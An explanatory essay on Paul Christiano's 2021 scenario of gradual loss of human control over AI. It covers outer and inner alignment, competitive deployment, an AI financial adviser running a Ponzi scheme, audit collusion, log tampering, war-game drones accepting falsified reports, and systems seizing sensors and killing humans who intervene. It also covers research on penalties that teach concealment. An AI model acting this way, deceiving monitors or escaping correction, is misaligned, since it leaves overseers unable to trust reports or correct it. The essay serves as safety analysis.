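# Competitive deployment of poorly understood AI in Paul Christiano's 2021 outer alignment failure story

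## What the 2021 story is and the terms it uses

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* is a short scenario about humans losing control of artificial intelligence (AI). Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, posted it in April 2021 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. In the scenario, firms and governments hand more and more of their work to AI systems that no human can check, partly because anyone who stopped alone would fall behind. People eventually and permanently lose the ability to correct the systems. Christiano thought several features of the scenario were unlikely and did not offer it as a forecast.

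Christiano had recently left the AI company OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him to its board in September 2026, says he led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. On 27 April 2021, he introduced his new non-profit organisation in *Announcing the alignment research center*. Three days later, in an open question-and-answer session titled *AMA*, he said he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work.

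Christiano wrote the story a few months before he posted it. A similar post by the researcher Andrew Critch, dated 31 March 2021, reminded him to publish. He called the piece informal and described it as the latest in a long line of gradually improving failure stories that a wider community had helped refine. His "What failure looks like", from March 2019, is an earlier example.

In the story, AI systems take over factories, shipping, investment and weapons design, and the economy grows enormously. The work soon becomes too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge the systems by results, such as whether the money arrives and whether cities survive in war games. Some systems cheat. Their owners penalise every fraud they later discover and add cameras, audits and cross-checks, which works for a long time. Many people are frightened that they no longer understand their economy or their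 army, but no country can stop alone without giving up its military position, and life is improving by every measure anyone has. By the end, AI systems build and defend the sensors, which here means every channel through which people learn what happened, including cameras, accounts, audits and reports. The systems then corrupt or seize all of these channels and stop or kill the humans who try to intervene, which leaves humans dead or powerless while the records show only good news.

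### Intent, outer and inner alignment

Christiano uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do," a property he later called intent alignment. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned system can still make mistakes. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to get what the employer wanted.

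An automated financial adviser in the 2021 story illustrates the other terms. Suppose its developers trained it by rewarding it whenever the balance in the client's account went up. The client wants honestly earned money that will be there when she needs it. An intent-aligned adviser would try to give her that, though it might still lose her savings through bad luck or poor judgment. The adviser in the story instead puts her money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. Her balance rises on paper until she asks for the money and cannot get it.

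Outer alignment is how well the training objective matches what the designers want. Here the match is poor because a fraudulent balance earns the same reward as a real one. The people in the story improve it by adding a large penalty for any fraud a client eventually discovers. That removes ordinary Ponzi schemes, but a fraud the client never discovers would still score as well as honest management.

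Inner alignment concerns what the adviser has learned to pursue. Training selects for advisers that score well, but an adviser might do so while pursuing an unrelated goal. For example, it might behave well during training only because this keeps it in use and in charge of money. Better accounting would not help, because the balance was never its goal.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano tied the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" to a particular two-step research strategy. Researchers would first find an objective that captures what humans want well enough (outer alignment), then build a system that has internalised that objective (inner alignment). He doubted that the distinction works for classifying faults in a finished system, because most systems are not built in those two steps and he saw no general way to look at a system and say which part of it is the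 outer alignment.

This makes the title slightly awkward, as Christiano acknowledged when a reader asked about it. He had put "(outer)" in brackets to flag the assumption that the machines' intentions are natural extensions of the objectives people trained them on, because he considered it one of the least realistic parts of the story. The same reader asked whether the failure belonged to individual machines or to the whole system. Christiano answered that "every single machine in the story is misaligned", and that he meant intent alignment.

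His test was whether a machine does things it can easily tell its operators don't want, as opposed to making well-meaning mistakes for lack of information. The adviser puts money into the Ponzi scheme even though it can predict that the client will be unhappy to find out months later. The machines that build and defend the sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses in them for others to exploit.

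### The unaligned benchmark

The 2021 story assumes that AI works roughly like what Christiano calls the unaligned benchmark: the straightforward way to build a very capable system out of measured and judged results, without solving alignment. He had set out a version of it in 2018, with three parts that developers train side by side. Applied to the adviser, it would work like this:

- A predictive model learns what observations follow from a course of action. Given a series of trades, it predicts the statements, news and messages that would come back.
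- People look at sequences of actions together with the predicted observations, and give them scores. A reward model learns to predict those scores.
- A search procedure, modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, looks through long sequences of actions for the ones with the highest predicted score, and further networks learn to guide the search.

The system chooses the sequence of actions *a* with the highest expected *r*(*a*, *o*), where *o* is the observations that follow and *r*(*a*, *o*) is the predicted human score. The true state of the client's finances enters this calculation only through *o*, or through whatever a human scorer can work out by reading *a*. While people understand the trades, they can mark down a suspicious one, but once they no longer do, they can judge only the observations. Christiano worried that what reaches a sensor is far less constrained than the state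 of the world, so it will often be easier for a powerful search to produce observations that look good than to produce a good outcome.

He saw a separate danger in the trained networks. Many networks could perform equally well in training while encoding the wrong goals, and some would behave very differently in new circumstances. This is the inner problem, which the 2021 story mostly leaves out.

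The "benchmark" is what aligned systems have to compete with. An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that someone gives up by using an aligned system instead of the best unaligned one. Competitive pressure is what an actor expects to lose if it uses AI less, or more slowly, than its rivals. Christiano argued that a larger tax puts more pressure on everyone to give up on aligned AI and take their chances. He told Filan that this concern separated him from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent writer on AI risk. Christiano wanted an aligned system to do things as effectively as any other AI, and he thought this idea was much less central for Yudkowsky. In the story, nobody finds an aligned method as useful as the benchmark, and people deploy the benchmark.

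### What the story assumes

Christiano opened by saying that, compared with his own expectations, the story has alignment being somewhat harder, society handling AI more competently, and the outcome being worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes, meaning he saw roughly a 10 to 20% chance of things turning out at least that far from his expectation in that direction. Multiplying the three figures would not give the chance of all three happening together, because the axes are not independent. Hard alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, and a competent society makes it less likely. The percentiles also describe broad features of the world, so they are a poor guide to the chance of this particular sequence of events.

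A reader found it odd that the story combines a competent society with a worse outcome. Christiano replied that he expected people in the future to have more time to work on these problems, at least as measured by how much thinking gets done, and to make much more progress than the people in the story do. The story barely mentions alignment research. He wrote that a huge amount would be under way, much of it done by AI systems, but he assumed in the story that it does not succeed.

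The assumption about generalisation, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike its training, does more to shape the plot. Christiano wrote that his systems generalise "correctly", with the quotation marks, because they go on trying to make things look good by the standard of some augmented human judgment. To satisfy that goal permanently they have to capture all the sensors at once. He described two alternatives:

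- A system might care only about the training data recorded for copies of itself. It would then need to seize only the hardware it runs on.
- A system might have an arbitrary goal of its own and do well in training so as to gain power later. It could leave the cameras alone, provided that people could no longer take back the resources it controls.

Christiano thought both would lead to broadly similar stories in which failure comes somewhat earlier. There would be more technical ways to avoid failure in those stories, but extra sensors would help much less. He chose the "correct" version because he particularly cared about outer alignment and because it is simpler, and he expected some researchers to find the resulting failure extremely implausible.

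The story is set in a world that takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to the singularity, the point at which technological change outruns human understanding. Christiano's guess was between 3 and 30 years, depending largely on where one starts counting, and three felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much faster change would make the story much scarier, and a much slower one significantly less so, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. Later in 2021, he gave Filan a figure of one to five years for the time between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. This is a different interval, but the figure is close to the fast end of his earlier range.

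The story also requires machine learning to work well over long horizons. Otherwise, nobody would have to adopt it to stay competitive, and the systems would be less able to form long-range plans of their own.

Of these assumptions, Christiano seemed least comfortable with the competence of society. He suspected that things would more likely fall into disorder much earlier, with AI systems committing widespread fraud and theft while the institutions that should correct them break down. When a questioner in the *AMA* asked him to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and to say why, he answered "kind of like this story, but" with changes. People would not even be using the best available practices. The systems' long-term predictions would not reflect the chance of a general collapse, so they would not elaborately seize the sensors, and things would drift gradually while everyone complained.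 The biggest change concerned warnings. In the story, people fix every problem that anyone can explain to them, leaving only problems beyond human comprehension. Christiano's best guess was that the remaining problems would be fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently.

### What a scenario can show

A scenario like this is mainly useful for testing whether a belief is coherent. Someone who believes that people could lose control of AI without a sudden coup, and while apparently taking precautions, should be able to describe a sequence of events in which each step follows from the last. If every attempt relies on someone behaving absurdly, that counts against the belief. Writing the steps down also lets other people look for any that fail.

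It can show which assumptions the ending depends on, including ones that are easy to miss. A reader asked Christiano why no security system would earn a large reward by exposing the plan to take over the cameras. He replied that the story requires a plan that does not look clearly bad to humans even after someone has pointed out every catch in it. He named this strong requirement as one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view. Without it, people could train systems to explain the danger to them, which would give them something to act on.

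A scenario doesn't establish how likely it is. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but can only make it less likely, and one coherent path to disaster doesn't show how many equally coherent paths lead elsewhere. Christiano's numerical estimates of the danger were separate judgments about much broader classes of events than the 2021 story. In 2021 he told Filan that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allowed for the chance that alignment succeeds. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told Patel that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%.

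Readers therefore need evidence from outside the story to judge how seriously to take its mechanism. Some of that evidence is argument, mainly about whether competition or misalignment causes the disaster, which affects what would prevent it. Researchers can also use formal models of technology races to work out when a competitor, given stated costs and payoffs, would deploy a system it has not audited. Experiments can test whether systems trained on measured results learn to mislead the people who score them, and whether competition makes this worse. Firms and governments have also had years to choose between caution and keeping up with a rival, and their conduct is the most direct evidence on the story's account of human behavior.

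## How people come to rely on systems they cannot check

The civilian part of *Another (outer) alignment failure story* begins with a period of automation in which, Christiano wrote, everything still "kind of makes sense to humans". Machine-learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Others design factories and the robots inside them, help programmers write code, and choose investments using complicated forecasts and machine-written audits. New power plants, warehouses and roads go up very quickly. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms being built and want a share.

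### From judging plans to judging results

People then lose track of exactly what the robots in a factory are doing and why, so they can't weigh a design's cost against its quality or say why one design is better than another. Arguments for an investment start to depend on claims about where the whole economy will be in six months. Some of these claims are about familiar things, such as the price of electricity, but the people reading them can't judge whether they are reasonable.

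While engineers can follow a factory design, they can train the system by rewarding designs that look good to them. Once they can no longer follow the designs, they have to let the system build the factory and see whether its products sell. Clients likewise reward a financial adviser when their accounts go up, and shareholders look at whether the company pays them.

In the February talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) said that this loss of understanding "pushes us increasingly" to train AI systems on the outcomes of their decisions. He compared this to breeding, where someone selects organisms by how well they do without studying how they make decisions. As with the unaligned benchmark, a system trained this way can raise its score either by improving the result or by corrupting the measurement.

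Christiano expected human understanding to fall behind because AI systems would be fast, very numerous, and trained on far more data about their own field than any person had seen. At present, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand it quite well, but AI could take over that job too. When an audience member objected, Christiano agreed that people would be more likely to understand the systems if there were fewer of them and more human labour went into each deployment.

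Christiano did not think ignorance was a disaster in itself. He said that if someone showed him an Amazon warehouse, he would not know what was going on, but he would trust that there was some reason for it. He expected that even in good futures, AI systems would do most of the work of catching other AI systems that misbehave. Relying on them is safe only if they are trustworthy, which depends on what training on results has taught them to do.

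### Two frauds and their repairs

The AI financial adviser was rewarded when its client's balance rose, so it put the client's money into a Ponzi scheme. Regulators eventually shut the fund down, but people with bad AI advisers still lost a lot. Testing the adviser with an occasional withdrawal might not have helped, since a Ponzi scheme pays out normally until new money runs short.

Christiano told a reader that a fraud like this involves many separate actions that help hide it. For example, an automated system that prepares financial statements might compare the reports it could issue and choose one that draws an auditor's attention away from the problem.

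The trainers respond by adding a large penalty for any fraud the client eventually discovers, so the systems are also scored on what comes to light later. By then the systems have enough data about fraud to learn the concept, and they plan actions that people won't eventually recognise as fraud.

In the other example, a factory's success depends on how auditors value its output. The factory colludes with the auditors and produces an excellent fourth-quarter report that doesn't correspond to any actual revenue. To fix this, the owner uses the corrected figures whenever someone later corrects an audit, and adds a big penalty. Christiano wrote that systems trained this way come to treat early figures as a signal of the real goal, which includes making sure that "nothing looks fishy next year".

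### Why a repair can teach concealment

Under both repairs, an undiscovered fraud still goes into the training record as an honest profit. An adviser could therefore do well by following either "manage the money honestly" or "avoid anything people will later find out". The two rules differ only where a fraud would escape discovery, and in those cases the record does not favor honesty. The same applies to the factory, where an inflated valuation stays in the record as the true figure if no later auditor corrects it. More careful audits leave fewer such cases, but each one that remains is still rewarded in full.

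For much of the story, the difference has little practical effect. As long as people understand the economy well enough to catch most frauds, doing the work properly is usually the easiest way to make sure that nothing looks wrong next year. An adviser that aims only to avoid being caught would then behave much like an honest one, until hiding a problem became easier than avoiding it.

Christiano used the example of software to show how each new check could lead to a more elaborate deception. If people judge code by reading it, the AI system that wrote it might flatter or deceive them. If they also run tests, the system might anticipate the tests and write code that makes them misbehave. If they wait to see how the code performs in use, the system might alter the logs that record errors. And if they connect to the server to investigate, it might already have replaced the program that lets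 them log in.

Christiano didn't expect systems to work through the whole list, because any half-measure that people catch earns a low score. He guessed that systems would make some of the smaller errors and then learn either not to misbehave or to misbehave only where people were unlikely to notice. He said it was "very unclear" which of these outcomes training would produce, and put the probability of the talk's conclusions in the tens of percent rather than calling them very likely. The 2021 story depicts the second outcome, so its repairs illustrate a possible result of penalties, not one Christiano thought they always cause.

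In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) used a simple mathematical model to work out when penalties have each effect. In the model, a system can work honestly, cheat openly, or use extra effort to conceal its cheating. It gets no reward for cheating that a monitor detects.

To apply this to the adviser with invented numbers, suppose that a satisfied client is worth 1 point, that auditors catch 90% of crude frauds and 20% of well-hidden ones, and that hiding a fraud subtracts 0.1 points. Ignoring any other downside of cheating, a crude fraud earns 0.1 points on average and a hidden one earns 0.7. Honest management takes effort worth 0.2 points, so it earns 0.8 if the market can supply the return the client wants. In that case, the adviser learns to be honest. If no honest strategy can produce that return, honest management earns nothing and the adviser learns to hide its fraud.

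The people in the story withhold the reward and also impose a large fine. With the same numbers, a fine of more than 3.5 points would make hidden fraud a worse choice than giving up. If auditors caught only 1% of hidden frauds, the fine would have to exceed 89 points. Hochberg found that a fine can deter concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than it flags honest work. The developer can't work out the necessary fine from the flagged cases alone, because they don't show how many frauds the monitor missed.

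The detection rates in this model stay fixed after the penalty is introduced. In the story, they would presumably fall as the economy becomes harder to understand, so a penalty large enough to encourage honesty at first might later encourage concealment.

Hochberg also compared penalties with two other repairs. Developers can remove the reward for cheating, whether or not anyone detects it, for instance by preventing a program from rewriting a test. Concealment then brings no advantage. Developers can also reward a system for reporting that a task is impossible, provided they check some of the reports. Both repairs are harder for the adviser's client. She can't remove the reward for a fraud she can't distinguish from an honest profit, and she can't easily check a claim that no honest investment would meet her target.

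Experiments have had mixed results. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training language models with a lie detector could make them honest or evasive, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties reduced cheating, including on programming tasks outside the training set. But the penalties relied on some information about the true reward or about whether the model had cheated, and people in the story gradually lose access to that information.

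### More audits, but only machines can understand them

In Christiano's story, people keep adding safety checks despite competition. "We audit the auditors," he wrote. AI systems predict the readings of many sensors so that anything odd will stand out. A threat against an auditor will show up on the office cameras or in recorded emails, and if someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can capture it.

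The people in the story can run these checks and stay competitive. When a reader suggested that some groups would build AI with even less care, Christiano agreed but said that spending on sensor networks and "rare expensive audits" was not slowing everyone else down very much by comparison.

People cannot understand what the auditors are examining. Factories mostly make parts for other factories. Academics study machines that AI has designed, and contribute little to the designs. Chief executives mostly decide how to delegate to AI, and they can talk as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants supply their talking points. An owner who doubts an audit can order another, but AI will write that one too. In time, people can no longer tell the AI systems' real warnings from false ones.

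A law requiring every firm to have its AI systems audited would change little in this story, since the firms already do this. Firms would have to change a great deal if the law let them use only systems that some human could check, but they would also lose much of what the systems can do.

The early frauds lead people to rely more on AI. Christiano called them representative of a broader class of "alignment warning shots", limited accidents that reveal a danger while people can still correct it. He told a reader that these accidents provide the justification for deploying systems that avoid human disapproval over longer and longer periods. Everyone knows that a sloppily trained system will betray its owner for a good training score, so people have stopped using such systems. They have fixed the faults they found in the remaining systems, which looks like a good reason to give those systems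 more work. The additional work makes the economy even harder to understand.

### Rivalry and the other reasons for continuing

In the civilian story, rivalry appears in investors' "super strong FOMO", or fear of missing out, but competition explains only part of this motive. An investor who stays out gives up a likely profit even if nobody else invests. Competitive pressure adds the further loss from falling behind investors who took part.

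Christiano's plainest statement about competition is that AI is "obligatory if you want to remain competitive". He treats this as a premise, and no firm in the story goes bankrupt for refusing to use AI. He told a reader that the AI systems themselves compete all the time, mostly in ordinary ways, such as when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers. The most explicit rivalry is the military one between countries.

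The other reasons in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* would apply even without a rival:

- People benefit. They get beautiful new homes and great products, and they become healthier, happier and better educated by every measure they have. Christiano wrote that, for the first time in a while, society seems to be improving for everyone.
- They are used to not understanding things. He remarked that most people were already numb to this in 2020. One reader was reminded of the financial products that few people understood before the crisis of 2007–08.
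- They can't point to any clear harm as long as things stay on track. The frauds they know about are ones they have already dealt with.
- They have no aligned method that is as useful, and the systems they do have are, as Christiano told a reader, "often useful despite their misalignment".

Most of the civilian story could happen without any rivals, though perhaps more slowly. If one company and one government ran this whole economy, they would still want the homes and products and would still have no better way to train AI. They could no longer judge plans, so they would keep rewarding results and penalising the frauds they discovered.

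Removing competition would make the biggest difference when people grow frightened. Christiano wrote that they still understand enough then to shut everything down, or to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. They don't, in his account, mainly because a country acting alone would become militarily irrelevant. Without a rival, a government could pause and lose only the benefits of the boom. It might still choose not to, since life is good and nobody can show what the harm would be.

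Competition with rivals explains well why frightened people fail to stop using AI, but it explains poorly why they adopt it in the first place, and it doesn't explain why the systems deceive them. If someone found an aligned method as useful as the existing one, firms could switch to it without falling behind, however fierce the competition. Christiano told a reader that people could have avoided the outcome in many ways, such as learning to build aligned systems, foreseeing the danger and making deals to avoid it, putting more forward-looking people in charge of institutions, or having a strong and competent world government. He said the story doesn't single out the lack of any one of these as the cause.

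## The military race and the regulation in the story

The military part of *Another (outer) alignment failure story* begins while people can still follow most of what AI systems do. Defence contractors use the systems to design new drones, and the US Department of Defense uses them to help decide what to buy and how to deploy it. People generally expect automated systems to control the drones in battle, because humans won't understand what is going on. Defence officials are frightened because they have no idea what a war would now look like.

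### Keeping pace with China

The officials' first priority is for the economy to boom as quickly in the United States as in China, because falling even a few years behind could plausibly make the country irrelevant. The drones depend on factories, computer chips and AI systems that the boom produces, so a civilian slowdown would soon weaken the military. This gives the government a security reason not to restrain an investment bubble that it might otherwise have tried to slow.

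Christiano tells the story from the American side. China has a boom too, but he describes no Chinese officials and doesn't say how China would respond if the United States slowed down.

As the boom goes on, automated procurement systems buy weapons from fully automated contractors, and even commanders stop understanding the resulting forces. Nobody can work out what would happen if two armies tried to shoot down billions of drones while disrupting each other's communications, or if a long war turned into attacks on each side's industry.

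By this stage many people are scared. Christiano compares their situation to being on a train that is already too fast to jump off and gets noticeably faster every month. A country could still shut down its new factories, but its AI systems can show it what would happen if China did not do the same. Christiano calls these predictions "good forecasts", though no country has tried stopping alone, so officials have no past case to compare them with. The story gives no figures for the loss from stopping alone, which a formal model of a race would have to include.

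In his notes on the story, Christiano wondered whether competition between the United States and China would lead to very fast adoption. If so, the race could do harm by taking away time that alignment researchers need, even if no government ever considered a halt.

Christiano told a reader that "rogue" AI, built by people who take even less care, could add to the competitive pressure, but that most of the pressure would probably come from more ordinary rivals.

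### A war game and its repair

With no recent war to learn from, the military judges its systems by elaborate war games, in which American cities stay safe. In an earlier game, however, the American drones let the opponents take a city as long as the opponents corrupted the communications coming out of it so that everything there seemed to be going well.

The financial adviser's fraud also produced good reports about a bad situation, but the war game adds an enemy who can help with the deception. The invaders wanted the city and the drones were scored on reports from it, so both could succeed if the invaders took the city and sent out good news. A defender that cared about the city itself would have no reason to accept that bargain, and Christiano called this defence system obviously misaligned.

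The trainers respond by also using satellites and other indicators. An invader then has to falsify those too, which makes the bargain harder to carry out but doesn't change what the drones are trying to achieve. The story doesn't explain how the trainers discovered the deception. In a game, the organisers can check who holds the city, whereas a government in a real war might have only the reports.

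The game helps answer a reader's question about why the AI systems in the story seem to be on the same team, rather than fighting each other as well as the humans. Christiano replied that they were not all on the same team, but that if many of them would do well in a world where humans are deluded, they would tend to bring that world about. He had no strong view on whether they would need to coordinate explicitly. He added that his assumption about generalisation makes such shared interests more common. Systems that only need the reports to look good can all succeed at once, which would be impossible if they each wanted the same territory.

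This makes the rivalry a weaker safeguard. An American government can rely on its own machines to expose any deception by Chinese ones only if its machines are trying to tell it the truth.

### How regulation deals with the drones

The story covers ordinary regulatory failure in one sentence. In some areas the rules never change and people work around them, in others corruption is endemic, and in others regulators adopt policies that AI-assisted lobbyists have pushed. Christiano doesn't develop any of these, and the ending doesn't depend on them. He gives much more space to a set of rules that works.

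Drones are everywhere the law allows. Eventually they can do serious harm in ways that are very hard to trace to any person or company, and every city needs automated defences. If a city's defences are missing or sloppy, drones come in to steal, kidnap and extort. Christiano calls this terrifying, but adds that it never gets quite that bad, because people see it coming and try very hard to prevent it. Even a city council that distrusts AI has to use it to defend against drones, a pressure that has little to do with China.

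Governments eventually find that making attacks easier to attribute works better than local defences. Suppose a company's drone injures someone. Cameras and detailed records link the drone to the company, which has to pay for the damage. The payment counts against the AI systems that planned the flight, and systems trained on such cases learn to avoid actions they can predict will be penalised. Christiano describes the harm as feeding back, in effect, into the reward of every AI in the world.

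The public doesn't understand how the system works. People see a lot of extra cameras and some complicated bookkeeping, and they know that they are pretty safe. Automated regulators and police come to run the system alongside autonomous companies. They keep complete inventories of everyone who could build a drone capable of killing, and they constantly upgrade the system so it doesn't fall behind the technology as static rules do.

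The regulations in the story cover every AI system and give the public the safety it asked for, so the story is not about governments failing to regulate AI or industry capturing the regulators. But like the penalties for fraud, the regulations punish only harm that someone traces, and AI systems build and maintain the machinery for tracing it.

Christiano thought liability would extend well beyond drones. Replying to the commenter Wei Dai, he wrote that people in this future would not deal with totally unregulated physical systems. Whenever he came near a machine, he would want someone to be legally liable for it or to have put down a deposit, with enough monitoring for him to be confident they would pay. He noted that the state usually provides this today, and private security sometimes does.

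Wei Dai had asked what would stop people from going collectively insane as nations and political factions aimed AI-powered propaganda at each other. Christiano answered partly that automated systems would examine most messages before he did, and that people who wanted him to read something would usually have a deposit or legal liability at stake. An attacker would then lose something even if the defenders noticed the manipulation only afterwards.

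Wei Dai doubted that a filter could tell an ordinary conversation about morality from one that an AI had optimised to convert the listener. Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing one, so an equally capable defender should see what the attacker sees. Wei Dai worried most about false philosophical claims, where neither the listener nor the listener's AI might find the error. Christiano thought people would mostly put off hard moral questions until rapid change was over. He thought the whole problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, although it didn't seem particularly hard in principle, and he compared it to cybersecurity.

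### Which measures governments adopt

None of the drone rules makes the United States much less competitive. According to *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, this is because people can tell whether a proposal would reduce competitiveness, and they strongly prefer to get what they want without such a loss. Governments therefore readily adopt rules that bring safety they can measure without weakening them much against their rivals.

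| Measure | Benefit people can see | Cost against rivals | Outcome in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, records and inventories of drone builders | Attacks lead back to someone | Little | Governments adopt it |
| Liability for drone attacks | Cities are safe | Little | Governments adopt it |
| Treaties against some of the worst offences | Nobody seems to be dying | None mentioned | States sign them |
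| One country halting alone | None that anyone can demonstrate | Military irrelevance | No country does it |

Governments in the story prefer regulation that doesn't put them behind their rivals, but this preference doesn't rule out every measure that would. Christiano doesn't say what a government would do about a visible danger that it could only remove by falling somewhat behind. The only measure in the story that would put a country far behind is a unilateral halt, which would also do little to reduce the danger.

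Over time, this filter favors safety measures that are easy to adopt and have visible results. Adding a camera or a stricter penalty is easy, and people can see whether reported attacks go down. Slowing construction until engineers understand the factories is much harder, and it protects against a failure that hasn't happened yet. Governments can adopt every easy measure while their understanding falls further behind.

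The rival states still cooperate in some ways. They agree to treaties that ban some of the worst offences, and people can tell that the treaties at least partly work because nobody is dying, but they can't tell what the treaties really do. Academics study the treaties and sometimes suggest slight improvements, as they might study a complex biological system they have little hope of understanding.

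One reader questioned how people could tell even that nobody was dying. The reader already relied on news sources, and horrible things could be happening around the world without their knowledge. In the story, this problem grows once machines build the communications network, because a low death count is then only as reliable as the systems that report it.

### Why no war breaks out

The reader who asked about the AI systems being on one team also found it odd that the story contains war games but no major war, given how often countries have fought in the past. Rapid technological change makes it more likely that some country will gain an advantage, or think it has one, and try something risky. The reader accepted that there had been no major war for about seventy years, partly because of nuclear weapons, but doubted this would last. For example, a country might learn to shoot down nuclear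 missiles or prevent their launch.

The reader also suspected that the long peace was partly luck or an observer selection effect, meaning that people can only look back on a history they survived. Christiano thought luck was a reasonable explanation but was extremely sceptical that selection effects should change the conclusions drawn from those seventy years. He said he had left out a war mostly because of the recent trend. A war might come before things heat up, and the takeoff would then feel shorter than the preceding seventy years.

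Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough test of this reply. After *n* years without a major war, the rule puts the chance of at least one in the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If seventy years had passed without one, and the three years of the boom were no more dangerous than ordinary years, the risk during the boom would be 3/74, or about 4%. If the boom were as dangerous as twenty ordinary years, the risk would be 20/91, or about 22%. Christiano's omission is reasonable on the first assumption but more questionable on the second, which is closer to what the reader had in mind.

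AI might also make war less attractive. *ai prediction services and risks of war* suggests that AI forecasting could make international institutions cheaper, and war more expensive by comparison, but that the benefit might be small or slow to arrive. Forecasts could also make domestic opinion matter more in foreign policy. The effect of that is harder to predict, because a war can harm some people in a country and benefit others.

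Because no war breaks out in the story, the army's good record comes from exercises. Defence officials stay frightened because they have never seen how their systems behave in real combat, and they know that the fighting would happen extremely quickly. A limited war might have revealed a failure like the one in the war game, but it would have done terrible harm.

### Could both countries have stopped?

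Another reader suggested that once people become scared, they could at least try using AI negotiators to broker an international agreement to stop developing the technology until they understood it better, with AI-designed systems for surveillance and enforcement. The reader asked whether anything in particular made this infeasible.

"I don't think this is infeasible," Christiano replied. It wasn't the intervention he was most focused on, but he thought it "may be the easiest way to avoid this failure." He also saw it as an important way that early preparation could help. Governments would presumably have better reason to make such a deal if researchers already understood the alignment problem and had correctly anticipated the trouble.

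The military race in the story gives a frightened country a reason not to stop alone. The story gives no argument that the United States and China could not stop together, and it doesn't describe them trying and failing.

A joint halt would also do much better than a unilateral one under the competitiveness filter, because neither country would fall behind the other. Each would still have to give up the benefits of the boom, and would need to know that the other had stopped. A third country that carried on could also bring the pressure back.

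The reader's plan is weakest on this last point because it relies on AI to check compliance. Inspection systems trained like the financial adviser might hide violations instead of reporting them, so people would need a way to check for themselves.

An agreement would be easier early on. People could verify a complete halt more easily than a limit on what factories may produce, because an inspector who has no idea what a factory makes can still see whether it is running. Later in the story, nobody can tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI system, so an agreement that banned only the weapons would depend entirely on AI systems' answers.

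*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments act before they reach this stage. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Because the parties don't trust each other, they would verify what AI chips were being used for and track the chips themselves, which inspectors can count without understanding the systems that run on them.

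## When human correction stops working

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people lose control of their machines gradually during the boom, as they lose one means of correction after another. Each loss leaves them with cruder ways to respond. They stop understanding the systems, then find that it would be too damaging for any country to stop using them on its own. Later they can no longer improve the sensors or tell true warnings from false ones. Machines physically seize the sensors only at the end.

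These stages overlap, and people can pass one without noticing, so the point of no return, after which correction is impossible, has no obvious date in the story.

### Understanding the systems and stopping alone

Once engineers can no longer understand a design, they can't reject it before it's built, and they can correct only the faults that measurements reveal. They can still switch things off, since closing a factory takes much less understanding than judging its plans.

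A country that shuts down its AI systems unilaterally falls further behind as the boom speeds up. As an invented example, suppose two rival economies are the same size and one stops growing for a year. The other ends the year about 1.4 times as large if it doubles every two years, and four times as large if it doubles every six months. A pause that a country could survive early in the boom might ruin it later. After that, a halt needs the rival's agreement, which Christiano thought feasible.

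In December 2021, Christiano gave Filan two reasons people would find it hard to take work back from AI systems. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who distrust it have no comparable alternative, and agreeing to do without it may be a very hard coordination problem. They may also not know whether things are going well. He imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems as capable as humans. If people discovered that the systems were working against them, the systems might already control the machinery people would need to delegate to anyone else, and could stop them from trying.

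### Why people can't build better sensors

If people can't tell whether things are going badly, the natural remedy is better sensors. At first, people design the improvements themselves. When someone thinks of a way to deceive a camera, engineers add an instrument that would reveal the trick. Christiano wrote that while people understand what is happening in the outside world, there isn't much risk of something bad going unreported. Later, designing monitoring systems becomes too complex for people, and machines take it over.

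People can still ask the AI systems for a better sensor, but they have to judge it by measures they already have. Suppose a city has a hundred cameras and an AI system offers two designs for a new detector. One always agrees with the cameras, while the other sometimes reports an intruder where the cameras show an empty street. The second may be picking up real intruders that the cameras miss, or it may be faulty. Engineers could find out if they understood how it works. Otherwise they can only compare both detectors with their existing instruments, which favors the one that agrees with the cameras. Rewarding disagreement instead would favor a detector that raises alarms at random.

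Christiano argued more generally that people can use their present sensors to design new ones, but every design has to optimise something they can already measure. He thought people could escape this limit only by recognising good new ideas for extending their reach, or by thinking through problems before they happen. The people in the story are better educated than ever and have powerful AI tutors, but they learn far too slowly to keep up with the machines. This argument depends heavily on the pace of change, since people might develop the ideas they need in time if they had thirty years instead of three.

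People can close any gap in their monitoring that they can think of, as long as they can tell whether a new instrument detects something the old ones miss. Once they lose that ability, they can still order more instruments, but they won't know whether the new ones add anything.

### Warnings that carry no information

People train AI watchdogs to warn them of dangers they might not think of themselves. For a time, the watchdogs can explain how some odd development might cause trouble later, and people understand the explanation and act on it. But a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, true or not, and eventually people can't tell which are true.

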